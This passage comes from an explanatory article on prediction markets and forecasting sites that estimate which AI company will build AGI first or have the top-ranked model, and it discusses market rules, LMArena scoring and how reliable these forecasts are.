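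The June odds predate GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4. Astra was a reason to raise OpenAI's chance and Gemini 4 a reason to raise Google's again, so their effects may have partly cancelled out. Another 20 people had joined the company question by 26 October.

Manifold's traders disagreed with Metaculus, and with each other, about the favourite. OpenAI and Microsoft led the Manifold market in both rows of the table, but The Information reported around the end of 2025 that two other Manifold markets had Google DeepMind as the favourite. The rules may explain part of the disagreement with Metaculus. Manifold's *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?* closes at the end of 2029, while the Metaculus question stays open until 2075. If nobody has built AGI when the Manifold market closes, it pays out on whoever has made the most progress, which helps companies with an early lead.

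In April 2026, traders in another Manifold market, *Will AGI come from a company whose primary product involves selling a model*, put the chance at 67%. The market covers companies whose main product is access to a model over an API, a connection that lets other programs use it. Its rules include Google, although Google earns far more from advertising. Two months later, Metaculus forecasters gave Alphabet, Anthropic and OpenAI a combined 81% chance. The two numbers conflict unless the sites' different definitions of AGI explain the gap.

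The way a question categorizes companies can also reverse the meaning of a forecast. In September 2025, traders in Manifold's *In 2028, will traditional Big Tech be clearly ahead of AI-specific companies* gave a 31% chance that Big Tech would be. But the rules count anything developed inside DeepMind as the work of an AI-specific company, so the market could resolve to "no" even if Google DeepMind were far ahead in 2028. Someone who read only the title might take 31% as a forecast that Google would decline.

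### Betting on the best model

People bet much more on who will have the best model on a given date. Kalshi and Polymarket, the two biggest prediction markets, take these bets in real money. A contract pays $1 if the named company has the best model on that date and nothing otherwise, so a price of 40 cents implies a chance of about 40%.

Kalshi settles its contract on the best AI at the end of 2026 by the ranking on LMArena. Visitors to that site see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. LMArena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which resembles the Elo ratings used in chess:

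chance that voters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

In November 2025 Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first with a score of 1452, according to Good Judgment Open's *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first* (2025). A new model scoring 1462 would take first place, and the contract would pay out in full, even though voters would prefer the new model to Gemini only 51.4% of the time.

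Small differences in quality can therefore cause big changes in the odds. In January 2026, Google's chance of being first in November 2026 fell 12 points in a month to 41% on Good Judgment Open, another forecasting site, while OpenAI's more than doubled to 20%. *Google's New TPU Chips and the Competitive AI Landscape* (Miller, 2026) reports that in late April, Polymarket's odds of Google having the best model in June were 31.5%.

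By June, traders in Polymarket's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* gave Anthropic 67% and Google 15%. They had bet less than $12,000 in total, so a few people could have moved the price. By 14 August, traders had bet $8.7 million on Kalshi's contract for the same date. They gave Anthropic 66%, OpenAI 14.5% and xAI 9.4%, which left roughly 10% for all other companies, including Google.

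Two months later, the odds on Polymarket of having the best model at the end of October were 70% for Google, 23% for Anthropic and less than 1% for OpenAI, according to 吳 (2026), in *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場*. Despite OpenAI's low odds, its GPT-6 Astra was only two points behind Google's new leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, on the Artificial Analysis index when Carbon came out later that month.

Traders also make money by spotting releases and rumours early. Around GPT-5's launch in August 2025, a day trader noticed that people were misreading a ranking site in OpenAI's favour. He bought Gemini contracts at about 40 cents and sold them within hours at 87, according to Hindustan Times' *Gamblers Now Bet on AI Models Like Racehorses* (2025). After Elon Musk posted that xAI's Grok was better than GPT-5, the price of a Grok contract rose more than 500% and then lost nearly all the gain. Another trader searched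 the public code of Google's products for signs of an unreleased Gemini model. Such research helps predict next week's ranking but has little to do with who will build AGI.

New models also arrive often. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta released 12 between 7 October and 18 November 2026, and 44 in the year to 18 November, according to Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026). Even the withdrawal of Fable 5 in June could have changed the ranking at the end of that month, though it did not affect what Anthropic could build.

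### Why the long-term odds barely move

A simple model shows how monthly odds can swing while the odds for a distant date stay still. Suppose that each month there is a chance m that the lead in AI is up for grabs. When that happens, today's leader wins it back with probability q. The chance that today's leader is in front after t months is then:

P(t) = q + (1 − q)(1 − m)ᵗ

This example assumes a one-in-five chance each month (m) that the lead is contested again, roughly in line with how often it has changed since 2023, and a one-in-three chance (q) that Google wins each contest. If Google leads today, it has an 87% chance of leading next month. If it doesn't, its chance is 7%. After a year the chances are 38% and 31%, and after four years, at about Metaculus's median date for AGI, both are 33%. On these assumptions, a successful release should greatly change a lab's odds of leading next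 month but have almost no effect on its odds of leading in four years.

But the model assumes that being ahead doesn't help a company stay ahead. If using AI for research made leads last longer, m would be smaller. With m at 2%, today's leader would still have a 59% chance of leading after four years, and forecasters should pay close attention to each release.

The stable odds for Alphabet might therefore mean that Metaculus users don't expect a lasting lead. Consistent with this, in June 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that a single AI company would dominate the world economy five years after AGI. Another possibility is that many people may have made a forecast once and never updated it. Anthropic's rise shows that either some users responded to events or those who joined later rated Anthropic's chances higher.

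### How reliable the forecasts are

Only 60 to 130 people have answered each of the main questions on who will build AGI. They probably read much of the same news, so their errors are likely to be similar. The typical forecaster may not be especially skilled either. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that Metaculus's selected professional forecasters do considerably better than its ordinary users taken together.

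Some of the smaller markets look careless. In May 2026, Manifold's *AI Singularity (props)*, a market with 11 traders, gave OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each a 14% chance of announcing AGI before 2027, and Google DeepMind 12%. These odds are so similar that the traders probably hadn't thought seriously about how the companies differ.

The better evidence for prediction markets comes from elections. According to The Straits Times' *Prediction markets face US midterms test as election bets soar* (2026), academic studies have generally found them well calibrated, which means that events priced at 80% happen about 80% of the time. Even a well-calibrated market will sometimes be badly wrong. The Daily Upside's *Midterms to Subject Prediction Markets to Reputational Stress Test* gives the example of a candidate for governor of Wisconsin who lost her 2026 primary after being given a 95% chance of winning.

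Researchers can measure calibration on elections because there are thousands of contracts and the results arrive within months. Forecasts of who will build AGI first are harder to check, because there will be only one first AGI and several of the Metaculus questions may stay open until 2099.

A distant date also weakens the incentive to correct a bad price. The economist Robin Hanson said in the article on AI betting that people with slightly better information make more money. That works when a contract pays out this month. Suppose Google's contract for the first AGI cost 33 cents and a trader knew that its true chance was 40%. The expected profit would be 21%, but over a four-year wait that is less than 5% a year. The trader could earn about as much from a government bond, without the 60% risk of losing everything.

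Kalshi has a real-money contract on AGI, but it settles on what companies announce. In June 2026 it implied a 64% chance that some company would officially announce before 2029 that it had achieved AGI, according to Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?*. The rules exclude phrases such as "near-AGI". Greg Brockman's remark in September that he believed OpenAI had achieved AGI would probably not have counted as an official announcement.

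An announcement is poor evidence of who built AGI first. *Forecasting AGI*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out that OpenAI could declare AGI for marketing, so a prediction market on whether it will announce AGI probably overstates the chance that it will have built it. A more cautious company might build AGI without announcing it.

A few questions about which AI company or model will win have been settled. In Good Judgment Open's *What organization's AI model will perform best in the 2025 ARC Prize*, forecasters gave OpenAI the best chance before the competition closed, at 29%, followed by "Another organization" at 28%, with Google at 17%. The winner fell under "Another organization". In May 2026 Kalshi traders gave OpenAI an 84% chance of going public before Anthropic. By August they had reversed their view, Lance! reports, and Anthropic went first in November. Two cases are too few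 to judge forecasters' skill, but the second shows that a confident forecast about these companies can go out of date within three months.

Metaculus and Manifold both put the chance that a company will build human-level AI first at around 90%, which fits the evidence on money, chips and past models. Their forecasts of which company will be first deserve less trust, because the sites disagree on the favourite and the outcome among Google, OpenAI and Anthropic depends on decisions their managers haven't made yet.

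### What one chance in three means

In June 2026, Alphabet's forecast chance of being first was 33.1%, less than seven points above Anthropic's. Alphabet was therefore the most likely single company, but the odds were still two to one that someone else would be first.

OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined 48%. On these figures, the first AGI was considerably more likely to come from one of those two independent companies than from Google, although Google was the most likely single developer.
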